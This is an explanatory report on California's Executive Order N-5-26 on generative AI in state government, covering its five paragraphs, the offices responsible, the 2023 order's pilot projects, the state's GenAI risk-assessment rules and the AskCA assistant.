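# California's Executive Order N-5-26: generative AI in state services and the offices and rules that govern it

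## What Executive Order N-5-26 says and which offices must carry it out

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026, directing state agencies to use more generative artificial intelligence (AI) and to write rules for buying and using it safely. The order's five numbered paragraphs cover the assurances that companies might give when they bid for state work, the state's response when the federal government labels a company a security risk, the grounds for refusing a contractor, the use of generative AI inside government, and the marking of AI-made images. Nearly all of the work was due 120 days after the signing, on July 28, 2026.

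Generative AI (GenAI), such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt. The order does not define the term, but state law does. The text of the *Budget Act of 2024* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, describes GenAI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content" resembling the material it was trained on. The law firm Akin, in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), points to a broader definition of AI that the Legislature wrote into the Government Code for all state agencies. It defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

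The order extends beyond both definitions. Most of paragraph 4 concerns GenAI by name, and paragraph 5 concerns AI-made images and video. But paragraph 1 covers companies and "their technologies", and paragraph 3 covers any "entities" that contract with the state, so its wording could include a contractor that sells no AI.

### The two aims

In the preamble, Newsom said he wanted to increase the use of GenAI and protect against its misuse. The technology had developed quickly since September 2023, when he signed his first order on GenAI in state government. He expected it to make government more efficient, help find fraud, support research in fields such as drug discovery and fusion, and improve public health and safety. He cited pilots on highway congestion, rebuilding permits and firefighting. The misuses he listed were mass surveillance, manipulation of information and violations of civil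 rights. The preamble gives no measured results from the pilots and no examples of harm that has already happened.

Purchasing connects the two aims. Newsom called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The idea is that a company must accept the state's terms to sell to it. Once the company has written a policy against misuse for one large customer, it may find it simpler to apply that policy to everyone, and its competitors may then copy it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects roughly this, and adds that smaller companies might adopt California's terms as a credential even if they never sell to the state. It cites privacy law as a precedent, because companies often apply California's privacy rules everywhere.

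The precedent is a loose one because a purchasing condition binds only companies that want the state's business, while a privacy statute applies to companies regardless. Ropes & Gray also bases its forecast on the size of California's economy and on the 33 of the top 50 AI companies based there, though it concedes that not all of them contract with the state. State agencies' spending on AI matters more, but neither the firm nor the preamble gives that figure.

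Procurement was also attractive because of a White House plan published in March 2026, ten days before Newsom signed the order. The plan proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, with an exception for a state's own procurement and use of AI. Ropes & Gray thinks Newsom's order was designed to fit that exception. *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), a commentary in Bloomberg Government, also treats the order as a way to regulate AI through purchasing, after years of argument over how to oversee AI.

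### What a governor's order can command

The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), quoting a 1980 opinion, defines an executive order as "a formal written directive of the Governor" that guides subordinate officers in carrying out the law. The governor's power to issue orders comes from the state constitution, which vests "supreme executive power" in the governor, and from a statute that lets the governor supervise executive officers. According to the same opinion, a governor cannot use an order to amend a statute or qualify how it operates, because lawmaking belongs to the Legislature. The opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling, but it relies on a 1909 California Supreme Court case for this limit.

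Emergencies are an exception. Under the Emergency Services Act, in the State of California's *2023 California Code* (2023), the governor's orders "shall have the force and effect of law". The governor can use this power only to carry out the act, as the National Law Review notes in *What Authority Exactly Does The Governor Have Under The Emergency Services Act?* Newsom did not invoke this power in Executive Order N-5-26. He cited the constitution and statutes in general terms and declared no emergency.

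California's executive branch also includes officials whom voters elect separately, such as the attorney general and the controller. The governor can supervise them but cannot remove them, according to SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order*, an article on a different dispute. This limit hardly affects N-5-26, because the order's five numbered paragraphs assign work only to offices in the governor's own administration.

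Akin and the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for an April 28 budget hearing both say that the order lacks the force of law. Agencies are still answerable to the governor for carrying it out, but the order has no direct effect on outsiders. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, writes that the directives create no immediately binding obligations for private companies. In the closing clause, Newsom states that the order creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies or its employees, so a resident or vendor cannot rely on it to sue an agency that misses a deadline.

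The order would affect companies only through state contracts. If the governor adopts a new certification and the state writes it into its bidding documents, a company that wants the work must sign it. Ropes & Gray points out that a company that then misdescribes its safeguards faces the ordinary law on false claims and contracting fraud. Akin adds that the order would apply to vendors anywhere in the country and does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts.

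### The offices

The order assigns work to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and four bodies under it. GovOps is a cabinet-level agency that coordinates the state's purchasing, information technology and personnel work and oversees 13 departments, boards and offices, according to the California State Assembly.

The Department of General Services (DGS) runs state purchasing. The California Department of Technology (CDT) sets technology policy for state agencies, runs the state data center and helps departments plan and buy systems. The order assigns a separate task to the State Chief Information Security Officer (CISO), a CDT official.

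Newsom's order added to a purchasing system that already handled GenAI. It often names DGS and CDT together because both are involved in buying AI. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025), a notice from eight months before the order, listed the ways a department could then buy a product such as ChatGPT or Copilot: through CDT's contracts with cloud companies, from an online marketplace of offerings that CDT had approved in advance, or directly from a vendor or reseller. DGS's Software Licensing Program offered some of the same kinds of product. CDT also writes the rules for these purchases. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) announced GenAI policies, effective that February, which cover any GenAI that a state entity buys or builds.

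The Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) works with other departments to improve digital services. It began in 2019 as an office inside GovOps and became a department in 2023. The California State Senate's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) credits it with roughly 60 projects for 32 partner departments, and reports that in April 2026 it was not seeking new ones because of its backlog. Less than a month earlier, Newsom had given it a share in six more tasks. The California Department of Human Resources (CalHR), the last of the five, is the state's personnel department, and its clearest role in the order is in employee training.

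### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 concerns vendor certifications, statements in which a company bidding for state work attests to its safeguards and explains them. DGS and CDT had to recommend new ones to the governor, covering at least three kinds of misuse:

- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- the use of models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
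- violations of civil rights and liberties, among them free speech, voting, human autonomy and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

Paragraph 2 covers supply chain risk designations, which are federal findings that buying from a company endangers security. A designation can shut the company out of federal contracts. The CISO must review any new designation. If the CISO concludes that it is improper, DGS and CDT must issue guidance so that state departments can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The CISO may also review other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response. Newsom wrote this paragraph weeks after the Pentagon had designated the AI company Anthropic, but it covers only "new" designations and does not specify whether that includes any made before the order. It also does not define what makes a designation improper.

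Paragraph 3 required GovOps to recommend changes to the state's contractor responsibility rules. The state uses these rules to decide whether a company is fit to receive a contract, and it can suspend a company or declare it ineligible. The recommendations were to address only companies "judicially determined" to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. On a plain reading, this requires a court's finding, so an accusation, a news report or a settlement without a ruling would not be enough.

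Paragraph 4 lists the six tasks meant to spread GenAI within government. GovOps and its four departments share all six, and the order names no lead for any of them. Task 4(a), which covers employee access to AI tools, must follow procedures in the Budget Act of 2025. The Legislature had already set binding terms of this kind in the 2024 budget act, which barred GovOps from running GenAI pilots that would knowingly include sensitive personal information, minors' personal information, or student or medical records covered by federal privacy law.

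Paragraph 5 required CDT to write guidance for departments on watermarking images and video that AI has generated or significantly manipulated. Watermarks are visible or hidden marks that identify an image, video or sound as made or altered by AI. The guidance must match two sections of the California AI Transparency Act, a law for large GenAI providers that was then due to take effect on August 2, 2026, five days after the guidance.

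| Paragraph | Task | Responsible office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend new vendor certifications to the governor | DGS and CDT | July 28, 2026 |
| 2 | Review new federal supply chain risk designations | CISO; DGS and CDT issue any guidance | None |
| 3 | Recommend reforms to contractor responsibility rules | GovOps, consulting DGS and CDT | July 28, 2026 |
| 4(a) | Help employees get access to vetted GenAI tools | GovOps, with CDT, ODI, DGS and CalHR | July 28, 2026 |
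| 4(b) | Share good practice through the State Technology Council and the AI Community of Practice | Same | July 28, 2026 |
| 4(c) | Update the State Digital Strategy | Same | July 28, 2026 |
| 4(d) | Develop a pilot application or website that sorts state services by life event | Same | July 28, 2026 |
| 4(e) | Expand training on emerging technology, including AI | Same | July 28, 2026 |
| 4(f) | Publish a toolkit on data minimization (collecting and keeping only the personal information a program needs) and help selected departments apply it | Same | July 28, 2026 |
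| 5 | Issue guidance on watermarking AI-made images and video | CDT, with GovOps | July 28, 2026 |

The CISO's review has no set date because each new federal designation triggers it, and the order does not limit how long the CISO may take.

### How much the wording requires

Paragraphs 1 and 3 call for "recommendations", so DGS, CDT and GovOps meet their duty once they submit these to the governor. The governor has no deadline for deciding what to do with them, and nobody has to publish them. The certifications "may be incorporated" into contracting, but only "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations". Newsom had little choice about that last condition because a governor can't override a statute. If a certification conflicts with a purchasing statute, the Legislature has to change the statute.

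The order describes certifications "allowing entities" that seek state business to attest to their safeguards. Akin and Ropes & Gray both describe this as something the state would require of vendors. That may well be the intention, but the wording leaves room for a voluntary statement. The order also does not provide for anyone to check the statements, and Ropes & Gray lists outside validation among the questions still open in the spring of 2026.

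Some of the requirements in paragraph 4 are much more demanding than others. On July 28, one can check whether the state has updated the strategy, built the pilot and published the toolkit. But the order sets no number of employees, meetings or courses for the duties to "facilitate", "leverage" and "expand", so almost any activity would satisfy them. The resident-facing service in 4(d) is only a pilot, so the state could build it on time and never open it to everyone.

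The order does not require anyone to report to the Legislature. For the 2023 order, lawmakers used the budget to secure monthly progress meetings. California State Assembly staff wanted to ask the administration about reporting at the April hearing, and noted a common complaint about CDT, that members hear of things only after the fact.

Newsom's office described the order in stronger terms than the order itself uses. Its press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, says the order will "explore" stronger standards, but the same sentence refers to "ensuring" that companies "meet rigorous privacy and security standards", and the next paragraph says the order raises the bar for AI companies. Paragraph 1 of the order contains no privacy or security standard for vendors; it lists illegal content, bias and civil rights. The release also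 gives the certification work to GovOps, while the order names DGS and CDT. Finally, the release refers to models that lack "technology" to prevent bias, while the order refers to "governance", which a company could show with a written policy.

Later official summaries also overstate the order. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* lists N-5-26 as requiring CDT and DGS to develop procurement standards, certifications and safeguards, and dates it ten days too early. The Assembly's staff wrote that paragraph 2 gives California authority to "override" federal procurement restrictions, but guidance to state departments can affect only what the state buys. In September, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom said he had directed his administration to "ensure" that AI procurement and adoption protect civil rights, civil liberties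 and privacy. Under the wording he signed in March, however, DGS and CDT could fully carry out paragraph 1 even if no company certified anything.

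## The 2023 order: its first pilots and the rules it left behind

Newsom's 2026 order builds on a purchasing system that came largely out of Executive Order N-12-23, which he signed on September 6, 2023. In the 2023 order he told departments to study what GenAI could do for the state and what could go wrong, write rules for buying it, train employees, and consider test projects in consultation with state workers or the organizations that represent them. In April 2026, staff of the California State Assembly listed the requirements and the reports that the administration had published by then. The main ones were:

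| Requirement | Published result |
|---|---|
| Report to the governor on the most useful applications and the risks | *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report*, November 2023 |
| Guidelines for purchasing, use and training | Guidelines in March 2024, and a toolkit to help departments apply them |
| Guidelines on the effects on vulnerable communities | December 2024 |
| New terms for project approval, purchasing and contracts | Summary in February 2025 |
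| Criteria for judging the effects on state workers | Reports in July 2024 and July 2025 |
| Joint analysis of threats to critical energy infrastructure | None listed |

Newsom had asked for public recommendations on the energy threats, so confidentiality alone does not explain the gap in the last row. The final workforce report was due in February 2025, according to the California State Assembly's agenda for a March 2025 hearing, but came out in July. By then the state had signed agreements for three GenAI tools, including one for a call center, without the finished criteria for judging how such tools would affect employees' work.

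### Five problems and ten one-dollar contracts

The administration began the pilots in January 2024 with a purchasing method called Request for Innovative Ideas, in which a department describes a problem and companies propose ways to solve it. Four departments put forward five problems:

- The Department of Tax and Fee Administration wanted to find answers faster for taxpayers who call, write or chat.
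- The Department of Transportation (Caltrans) wanted to analyze traffic patterns and reduce bottlenecks.
- Caltrans also wanted to find the places where pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users were most likely to be hurt.
- The Department of Public Health wanted to turn inspectors' findings at health care facilities into reports, with citations that match state and federal requirements.
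- The Health and Human Services Agency wanted to translate documents and web pages faster and more consistently.

In May 2024 the state announced that it would pay five companies $1 each for a six-month trial of generative AI tools, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). State employees would test the tools internally, and the public would have no access. Nick Maduros, then director of the tax department, said that if a tool did not serve the public better, "we're out a dollar." The $1 price limited what the state could lose on a bad tool but did not indicate what a working one would cost, and officials said they had no estimate.

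The California Government Operations Agency's *GenAI vendor contracts* page lists ten test contracts with six vendors. Caltrans had four, and each of the other departments had two with different companies, so they could compare rival products. The page links to the contracts but gives no test scores and no reasons for choosing one vendor over another.

Three tools went forward in April 2025, when the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government* (2025) announced agreements for the two Caltrans projects and the tax call center.

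### The tax call center

In 2022–23 the tax department's call center answered more than 660,000 calls, 17,000 emails and 127,000 chat messages on more than 40 programs, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project* page. Agents often had to search guides and manuals while callers waited, and some hung up.

The department chose a tool from SymSoft Solutions, a Sacramento company, that uses Anthropic's Claude to search more than 16,000 pages of reference material. A 2025 Sacramento Bee article, republished by Government Technology as *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, explains how it works. The system transcribes the call and removes personal information before passing the text to the AI assistant. The assistant identifies the caller's question, searches the reference material and drafts an answer. The agent then decides whether the draft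 is correct and answers the caller.

At first it was not certain that an employee would review every answer. In early 2024 the department told CalMatters that one always would, but LAist reported that a slide in the department's call for proposals required a product that could respond to calls and live chats itself. The department ended up with the more cautious design, in which an employee reviews the answer.

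The state planned to test the tool first on recorded calls to see how it would have handled them. The pilot took ten months instead of six. About a quarter of the agents began using the tool in late summer 2025, under a one-year contract worth $445,000.

An initial analysis found that it saved 1.5 percent of agents' time on calls. Thor Dunn, who runs the center, called this a major improvement, and the department estimated that it could answer over 10,000 more calls a year. That estimate is plausible, since 1.5 percent of 660,000 calls is about 9,900. But the center has 120 agents, so the saving equals the working time of fewer than two people.

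The 1.5 percent saving is also tiny compared with the problem the department hoped to solve. Call volume rises by more than half in the peak filing months, and the department typically reassigns 280 employees from other work to help. The tool might still be worth its price if it makes answers more accurate, which was one of the department's original goals, but neither the governor's office nor the Bee gave an error rate. There appears to be no later public evaluation, and the state's project page still describes the department as "testing" the technology.

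The pilot also led to a dispute over consultation. SEIU Local 1000, which represents the call center's employees, had contributed a supportive statement to the governor's April announcement. Five months later its president, Anica Walls, told the Bee that the administration had brought the union in too late to shape the tools. A GovOps spokesman replied that its teams had met with labor partners more than a dozen times about the 2023 order. Both accounts could be true, because the number of meetings doesn't show when or how the administration consulted the union.

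### The two Caltrans tools

Caltrans has published much more about its results, though in the state's nomination for an award from an association of state technology officials. The nomination, the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), reports that both Caltrans tools moved from testing into regular use across all 12 districts.

Traffic Mobility Insights, the congestion tool, went into production in August 2025. Accenture built the tested version on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Traffic engineers used to collect data by hand from seven systems, on subjects such as crashes, lane closures and weather. Now they can type a question in plain English and get an answer drawn from the combined data and nearly 1,500 policy documents, with links to the sources. Most queries take less than 45 seconds, while a corridor analysis used to take hours.

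The nomination also gives a 95 percent accuracy rate for detecting delays at station level. That rate doesn't measure how often the tool correctly answers an engineer's typed question.

Road Safety Insights followed on November 1, 2025. Deloitte used Google's Gemini in the pilot. The tool combines more than 30 datasets, including crash records and counts of pedestrians and cyclists, and applies AI models to street and satellite images. It then drafts a "digest" of a dangerous location, with suggested improvements and references to Caltrans standards. A safety engineer checks the draft before acting on it.

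In the first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers generated 560 digests. Each would have taken 20 to 30 hours to compile by hand, so the California Department of Technology estimates that the tool saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work.

That estimate is too generous. Sixty engineers working full time for two weeks put in about 4,800 hours, so they could not have produced 560 digests by hand in that period. Most of the drafts would not have been written without the tool, and their value depends on how many the engineers needed. The estimate also leaves out the time spent checking them. The usage figures are still good evidence that engineers wanted to try the tool. It will take longer to learn whether the tool prevents crashes, because Caltrans must first design and build the improvements.

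Caltrans set up a GenAI subcommittee in 2025 and appointed a permanent chief data and AI officer in February 2026. But it planned to finish its Responsible AI policy by December 2026, more than a year after the congestion tool went into production.

### The pilots without results

The governor's April 2025 announcement did not mention the public health and translation pilots. Public Health had tested products from Accenture and Ignyte, and Health and Human Services had tested products from Accenture and Smartling. The state seems to have published no accuracy figures, no evaluation and no decision to end either project. Publishing the results would help other departments, for example by warning them if a translation tool had failed on benefit notices.

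The California State Assembly's staff did not know the pilots' final outcomes either. For the April 2026 hearing, they suggested asking for the outcomes of all five pilots and the status of three second-round projects, which the governor's office had expected to finish by summer 2025. Those projects were meant to track housing plans, improve recession forecasts and summarize material for the Department of Finance's analysis of bills.

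### What the pilots cost

The three 2025 agreements cost $3.9 million in total, according to the Bee, so the two Caltrans tools account for roughly $3.5 million. The Legislature had not approved the original tests, because the administration ran them under the executive order. It usually reviews technology projects when it approves their funding, so a $1 contract does not go through that review.

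CapRadio's *Newsom announces new AI agreements for government work* (2025) reports that the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises lawmakers on the budget, objected to the governor's timeline as hasty just before the April 2025 announcement. LAO analyst Brian Metzker said the state did not have the "full scope and cost of the entire project," which the Legislature would normally expect before committing millions of dollars a year.

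He was right about cost. Caltrans had paid for the early work by redirecting money within its own budget. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the administration asked for another $16.4 million for the two tools, to cover seven positions, consultants and technical support. That was more than four times the total price of the previous year's three agreements. The agenda includes the LAO's advice on several other transportation requests but none on this one. According to the State of California's *California State Budget*, the enacted budget provided $7.2 million for one year, so the tools continued with less than half of what the administration had requested.

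### The steps before a department can use GenAI

The most lasting product of the 2023 order is a set of rules in section 4986 of the State of California's *State Administrative Manual*, which took effect on February 20, 2025. The purchasing, privacy and security rules apply to state entities generally, including those outside the governor's control. The rules on testing, project planning, acceptable use and training apply only to departments under the governor. For one of these, the main steps are as follows:

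1. The department defines the need, the intended use and the risks. It must also keep an inventory of high-risk uses, which a later section covers.
2. If it wants to run a proof of concept, it does so in a "sandbox," a test environment that CDT has approved and that is separate from working systems. It may use only public data at this stage, and must test for problems such as bias and false answers.
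3. It completes a GenAI risk assessment and a privacy assessment. An IT project that uses GenAI must also go through a planning process called the Project Delivery Lifecycle.
4. It includes a clause in its bidding documents and contracts that requires the contractor to disclose certain uses of GenAI.
5. It sends the risk assessment to CDT before it awards the contract. If the risk is moderate or high, it must consult CDT first and check the vendor against federal security and AI risk standards.
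6. Once the tool is running, a team drawn from several disciplines monitors it for new risks.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) created the planning process in step 3 for GenAI projects, as a more flexible alternative to the state's usual project approval, with planning in repeated rounds. CDT's *Project Delivery Lifecycle Workbook* (2025) describes the process as in a pilot phase.

The disclosure clause in step 4 came in when the California Department of Technology (CDT) retired Standard Form 1000 in the February 2025 letter that announced the new rules. Vendors had used the form to identify GenAI in the products they offered. CDT at one point renamed it the GenAI Reporting and Factsheet, and officials assured vendors that they would not use it to disqualify anyone, according to Industry Insider — California's *CDT Issues New Technology Letter on GenAI Updates*.

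Under the clause, a contractor must tell the state in writing if it will deliver GenAI or use GenAI in work that "materially impacts" a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The manual's examples include writing source code, examining nonpublic data and drafting reports without human review. A contractor that uses GenAI to polish an email would probably have nothing to disclose. But the contractor makes that judgment first, so the state may never hear of a use the contractor considers minor.

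Employees may not enter confidential, proprietary or sensitive state data into commercially available GenAI. They must check its output before using it, and a person must verify anything that supports a decision. The manual also forbids using GenAI to create information that "lacks broad factual verification or consensus," a rule that is hard to apply to a policy memo on a disputed question. Departments must make sure employees complete the training their jobs require, but are told only that they "should" consider basic training for everyone before a tool arrives.

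### How the risk assessment works

The California Department of Technology (CDT) issued the first version of the risk form, SIMM 5305-F, in January 2024. In July 2024 it added questions on consultation, department policies and user training. A major revision in February 2025 restructured the questions, changed the risk table and added sections on data types and safeguards. In August 2025 CDT added a step on labor relations. CDT's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) is the August version.

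The form applies to purchases, renewals and systems a department builds itself. It also covers free tools if employees enter state data into them, and tools the department bought before the form existed. If a department later turns on AI features it did not describe on its form, it must submit a new one. The manual exempts some purchases, such as furniture, office supplies and subscriptions to online news.

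In Part 1, the department identifies the vendor, product, model and version. It describes the current process, the parts GenAI will change and the planned safeguards. It then marks the kinds of data involved, from public statistics to Social Security numbers and medical records.

The risk level depends on three ratings, each low, moderate or high:

- **Impact.** Using a federal standard called FIPS 199, the department rates the harm that would follow if information leaked, if someone altered or destroyed it, or if the system stopped working.
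- **Data type.** Personal or confidential information is high, as is data that supports public safety decisions. Public information is lower, depending on whether it leads to a decision and whether an expert checks the result.
- **Use case.** The department compares its plan with a table of examples. Grammar and summarizing tools are low, while chatbots and code-writing tools are moderate.

The highest of the three ratings becomes the overall level, so a tool with a low impact rating and a moderate use is high-risk if it processes confidential data. This prevents a department from offsetting a serious risk with lower ratings. It also makes the table's examples a little misleading on their own. The table lists assessing people's eligibility for housing or income assistance as a moderate use, but such a system would almost always process personal information, which makes it high-risk. The Caltrans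 tools also seem to be high-risk, since they inform decisions about road safety and evacuation routes.

The department's chief information officer and information security officer sign Part 1. The chief information officer must also confirm that the department's labor relations officer has received and reviewed the form. The labor relations officer works for the department, so the August 2025 change doesn't guarantee that a union sees the form or has any say in the choice of tool.

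For a moderate or high rating, the department completes Part 2, which has 20 mandatory safeguards. For example, a person must verify the output, and the department must be able to provide the same service if the system fails. Cloud data must stay in the United States, and the vendor may not use the state's data to train commercial models. The system may not carry out improper mass surveillance. The department also explains how people will know they are dealing with GenAI, how they can correct or appeal an error, and whether the output affects access to housing, jobs, credit or health care. The agency-level chief information and security officers, or their equivalents, must sign Part 2.

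These rules rely heavily on departments' judgment of their own projects. CDT receives every form and can require consultation on a tool rated low, but consultation is automatic only if the department rates the tool moderate or high. The purchasing rule requires "consultation" and does not mention CDT's approval, although IT projects need approval under the separate planning process. Completed forms are confidential and may be exempt from public records requests because they describe security measures. Residents therefore cannot easily find out how a department rated a tool or whether the rating was reasonable.

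In October 2025 the California Department of Technology (CDT) introduced shorter "EZ" forms, beginning with one for general office tools. CDT's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025) explains that the form has pre-filled categories for common low-risk uses. A department selects the ones that apply, submits the form, and can then buy the tool. The change makes sense if departments were spending time on the full form for tools like grammar checkers. But the same office tool can carry very different risks depending on what employees type into it.

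### A tax chatbot and a memo tool

Two imaginary purchases show how the ratings work: a chatbot that answers residents' tax questions on a public website, and a tool that helps employees draft internal memos.

| Step | Tax chatbot | Memo tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Moderate | Low as a writing aid |
| Data type | Moderate for general questions; high if residents enter personal details | Low for nonconfidential material; high for personnel or legal matters |
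| Impact of a failure | Probably moderate, since wrong advice could lead to penalties | Probably low, since employees can write the memo themselves |
| Likely overall level | Moderate or high | Low, if employees keep confidential data out |
| Paperwork | Parts 1 and 2, and a privacy assessment | Part 1 or the short form, and a privacy assessment |
| CDT's role | Consultation before the contract award | Receives the form; the purchase can usually proceed |

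The chatbot's use rates as moderate because the table lists both resident-facing chatbots and tax recommendations at that level. Its data is harder to rate because, although a general question about sales tax involves no personal information, a resident may well type in a name and a taxpayer number. The department could try to remove these automatically, as the real call center tool does. It would still have to consider the text that residents enter, because the impact rating covers prompts as well as outputs.

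The chatbot would then have to meet the first safeguard in Part 2, human verification of the output. The call center tool meets it easily, since an agent reads each answer before the caller hears it. A chatbot that replies to the public within seconds has no one to read its answers first. CDT clearly expects departments to buy such chatbots, because it gives them a risk level and includes a set of pre-checked answers to common questions among its sample safeguards. But checking answers in advance is weaker than checking each one, and the mandatory safeguard does not specify whether it is enough.

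The memo tool seems to qualify for the short form, though the table leaves some doubt. Summarizing and grammar tools are listed as low-risk, but "drafting organizational documents" is among the moderate examples, next to eligibility assessments, so a department could reasonably put a memo in either group. In practice, the data employees enter matters more. If an employee uses the tool for a memo about a colleague's medical leave or a confidential bid, the use becomes high-risk. The low rating therefore holds only if employees follow the ban on entering confidential data. The same problem arises with Poppy, the state's own assistant for employees, which a later section examines.

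### What SB 896 put into law

Newsom or a later governor could withdraw the 2023 order, and CDT can revise its own forms. In 2024 the Legislature made part of the system harder to undo by passing SB 896, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. The February 2025 rules are based on that act and two other laws: AB 2885, which set common definitions of AI, and AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Under the manual, those developers include state entities that have built or substantially changed a GenAI system for public use since January 2022.

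SB 896 gave the governor's project a legal basis in the Government Code. In the California Legislature's drafts of the bill, the definitions include the GenAI report that Newsom ordered in 2023, and the next section assigns work to CDT under GovOps's guidance.

The act's clearest protection for residents is a disclosure requirement. According to a 2026 California Legislature bill analysis that summarizes existing law, a state agency or department that uses GenAI to "directly communicate" with a person about government services and benefits must include a disclaimer and explain how the person can contact a human employee. The State of California's manual cites the same section of the code, repeats both duties, and includes sample wording for the disclaimer.

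The manual is broader than the act in some ways. It requires a way to opt out of GenAI and speak to a real person. It also covers any content for government services that GenAI "created or substantially altered," even if an employee passes it on. When an agent at the tax call center checks a GenAI draft and explains it to a caller, the software is arguably not communicating with the caller directly, so the act may not apply. But if the agent pastes the draft into a live chat, the manual's wording seems to require a disclaimer. CDT could narrow that rule by revising the manual, but only the Legislature could remove the act's duty.

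## AskCA: the assistant that sorts state services by life event

California's government has hundreds of agencies, departments and programs, and residents often have to work out which can help. A family whose house has burned down may need new identity documents from one office, money for rent from another and a building permit from the county. Paragraph 4(d) of Newsom's order sets out a pilot that organizes services by "life event" rather than by agency, with events such as disaster relief, starting a business or finding a job.

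ODI responded with AskCA, an AI assistant that takes a question in everyday language and replies with next steps and links. In early December 2026 it was still a prototype for volunteer testers, but a job-matching tool that uses the same technology was open to everyone.

### From the Los Angeles fires to a call for testers

The idea for AskCA came out of the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, which destroyed more than 16,000 homes, businesses and other buildings, according to StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services*. After a disaster that large, displaced people normally go to an auditorium full of agencies and nonprofits to replace the documents they need to rebuild. Koji Kumpulainien, a deputy director at ODI, told a conference that his office thought of this search for help as "like a second trauma," Government Technology reports.

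In response, the California Department of Technology (CDT) and ODI built a recovery website that same month. CDT's *CA.gov/LAfires* (2025) describes it as a digital hub for displaced residents. Officials planned to use the same approach after the next earthquake or wildfire.

A website can group services around an event without GenAI. An assistant is more useful for questions that involve more than one category. For example, someone who lost both a house and a home business might want to know whether rebuilding aid affects an unemployment claim, and a website is unlikely to have a page on that.

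Newsom introduced AskCA on September 9, 2026, 43 days after the order's deadline. *Government, made easier* (California Governor's Office, 2026) invited residents aged 18 or older to sign up as testers. The state may still have met the deadline, because the order required it only to "develop" a pilot, and ODI had tried the prototype on small groups before the announcement. The governor's office did not say when the prototype was ready.

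Little has come out about the assistant since then. ODI's privacy policy and conditions of use for AskCA took effect on September 30. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California launches ‘Ask CA’ AI tool to help residents access government services* reported that the pilot phase would begin in October. The state does not seem to have announced that the pilot began, how many testers it has, or when AskCA will open to the public.

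### How AskCA answers a question

California Office of Data and Innovation's *About AskCA* and the office's privacy policy together describe a process with five steps:

1. The resident explains the situation without giving personal information. The prototype accepts typed and spoken questions as well as attachments, and a resident can add a ZIP code to find local services.
2. AskCA searches official state, federal and county sources in real time.
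3. It replies in English or Spanish, with next steps and direct links. Anthropic's Claude is the language model behind it.
4. Automated tools remove details such as names, addresses and emails before ODI saves the conversation for long-term review.
5. ODI's staff read conversations to find gaps and errors, and update the assistant.

The governor's announcement describes the second step differently, saying that ODI collaborated with Claude to build a "knowledge base," which usually means a prepared collection of information. AskCA could use both a prepared collection and a live search, but the state has not publicly explained how the two fit together. How much AskCA relies on each matters when a rule changes, because a live search can find an agency's new page the same day, while someone has to update a stored copy.

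Experts from state departments also help to improve the answers. They can choose good sources in advance and correct mistakes afterward, but none of the published descriptions includes an expert approving a reply before the resident sees it. The California Governor's Office therefore goes too far when it says that the experts' work "ensures" that verified sources support what residents read.

AskCA raises the same difficulty as the imaginary tax chatbot in the previous section, which had no one to verify its answers before residents read them. ODI may have persuaded CDT that sampling conversations is enough, or it may have other safeguards. Residents can't check because the completed risk form is confidential.

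### Where an answer can go wrong

A woman in Fresno who has lost her job might ask AskCA whether she can sell cakes from her kitchen. California allows this for certain foods once the cook has registered with the county or gotten a permit from it. A good answer would explain the county's process, mention any taxes and link to the right forms.

AskCA could miss city requirements. Many California cities, including Fresno, require businesses to register with the city and pay a local tax. ODI lists state, federal and county sources for AskCA's searches, but no city ones. If AskCA doesn't search city sources, the woman could follow every step correctly and still open without a registration she needs.

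The search could also find an outdated page. California raised the annual sales limit for home food businesses in 2022. If a county handout still gives the old limit of $50,000, AskCA could report it accurately and still mislead the user. A live search doesn't prevent this, because it can find old pages that are still online.

Even with the right page, Claude could misstate who qualifies. The law excludes foods that need refrigeration, but if the woman asks about cheesecake, Claude might tell her it is allowed because baked goods are on the approved list.

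The links protect her against some of these mistakes more than others. She can catch the error about cheesecake by opening the county's page and reading the list. But an answer that omits the city registration contains no link to it, so she would have to suspect the omission herself, which is hard when she doesn't already know the rules.

Questions about benefits can also be hard to answer because eligibility often depends on income, household size, age or immigration status, and ODI tells residents to leave out personal information. Residents can give their household size and monthly income without identifying themselves, but a cautious person may omit both. The assistant then has to ask for more details or give a general answer that may not apply.

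The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Conditions of use* (2026) says that residents use AskCA at their own risk and that the state does not guarantee accuracy. It tells them to "always double-check important info with the actual state agency." That is sensible advice for a prototype, but checking requires some of the work that AskCA is meant to save. A resident who has the right link at least knows which agency to call.

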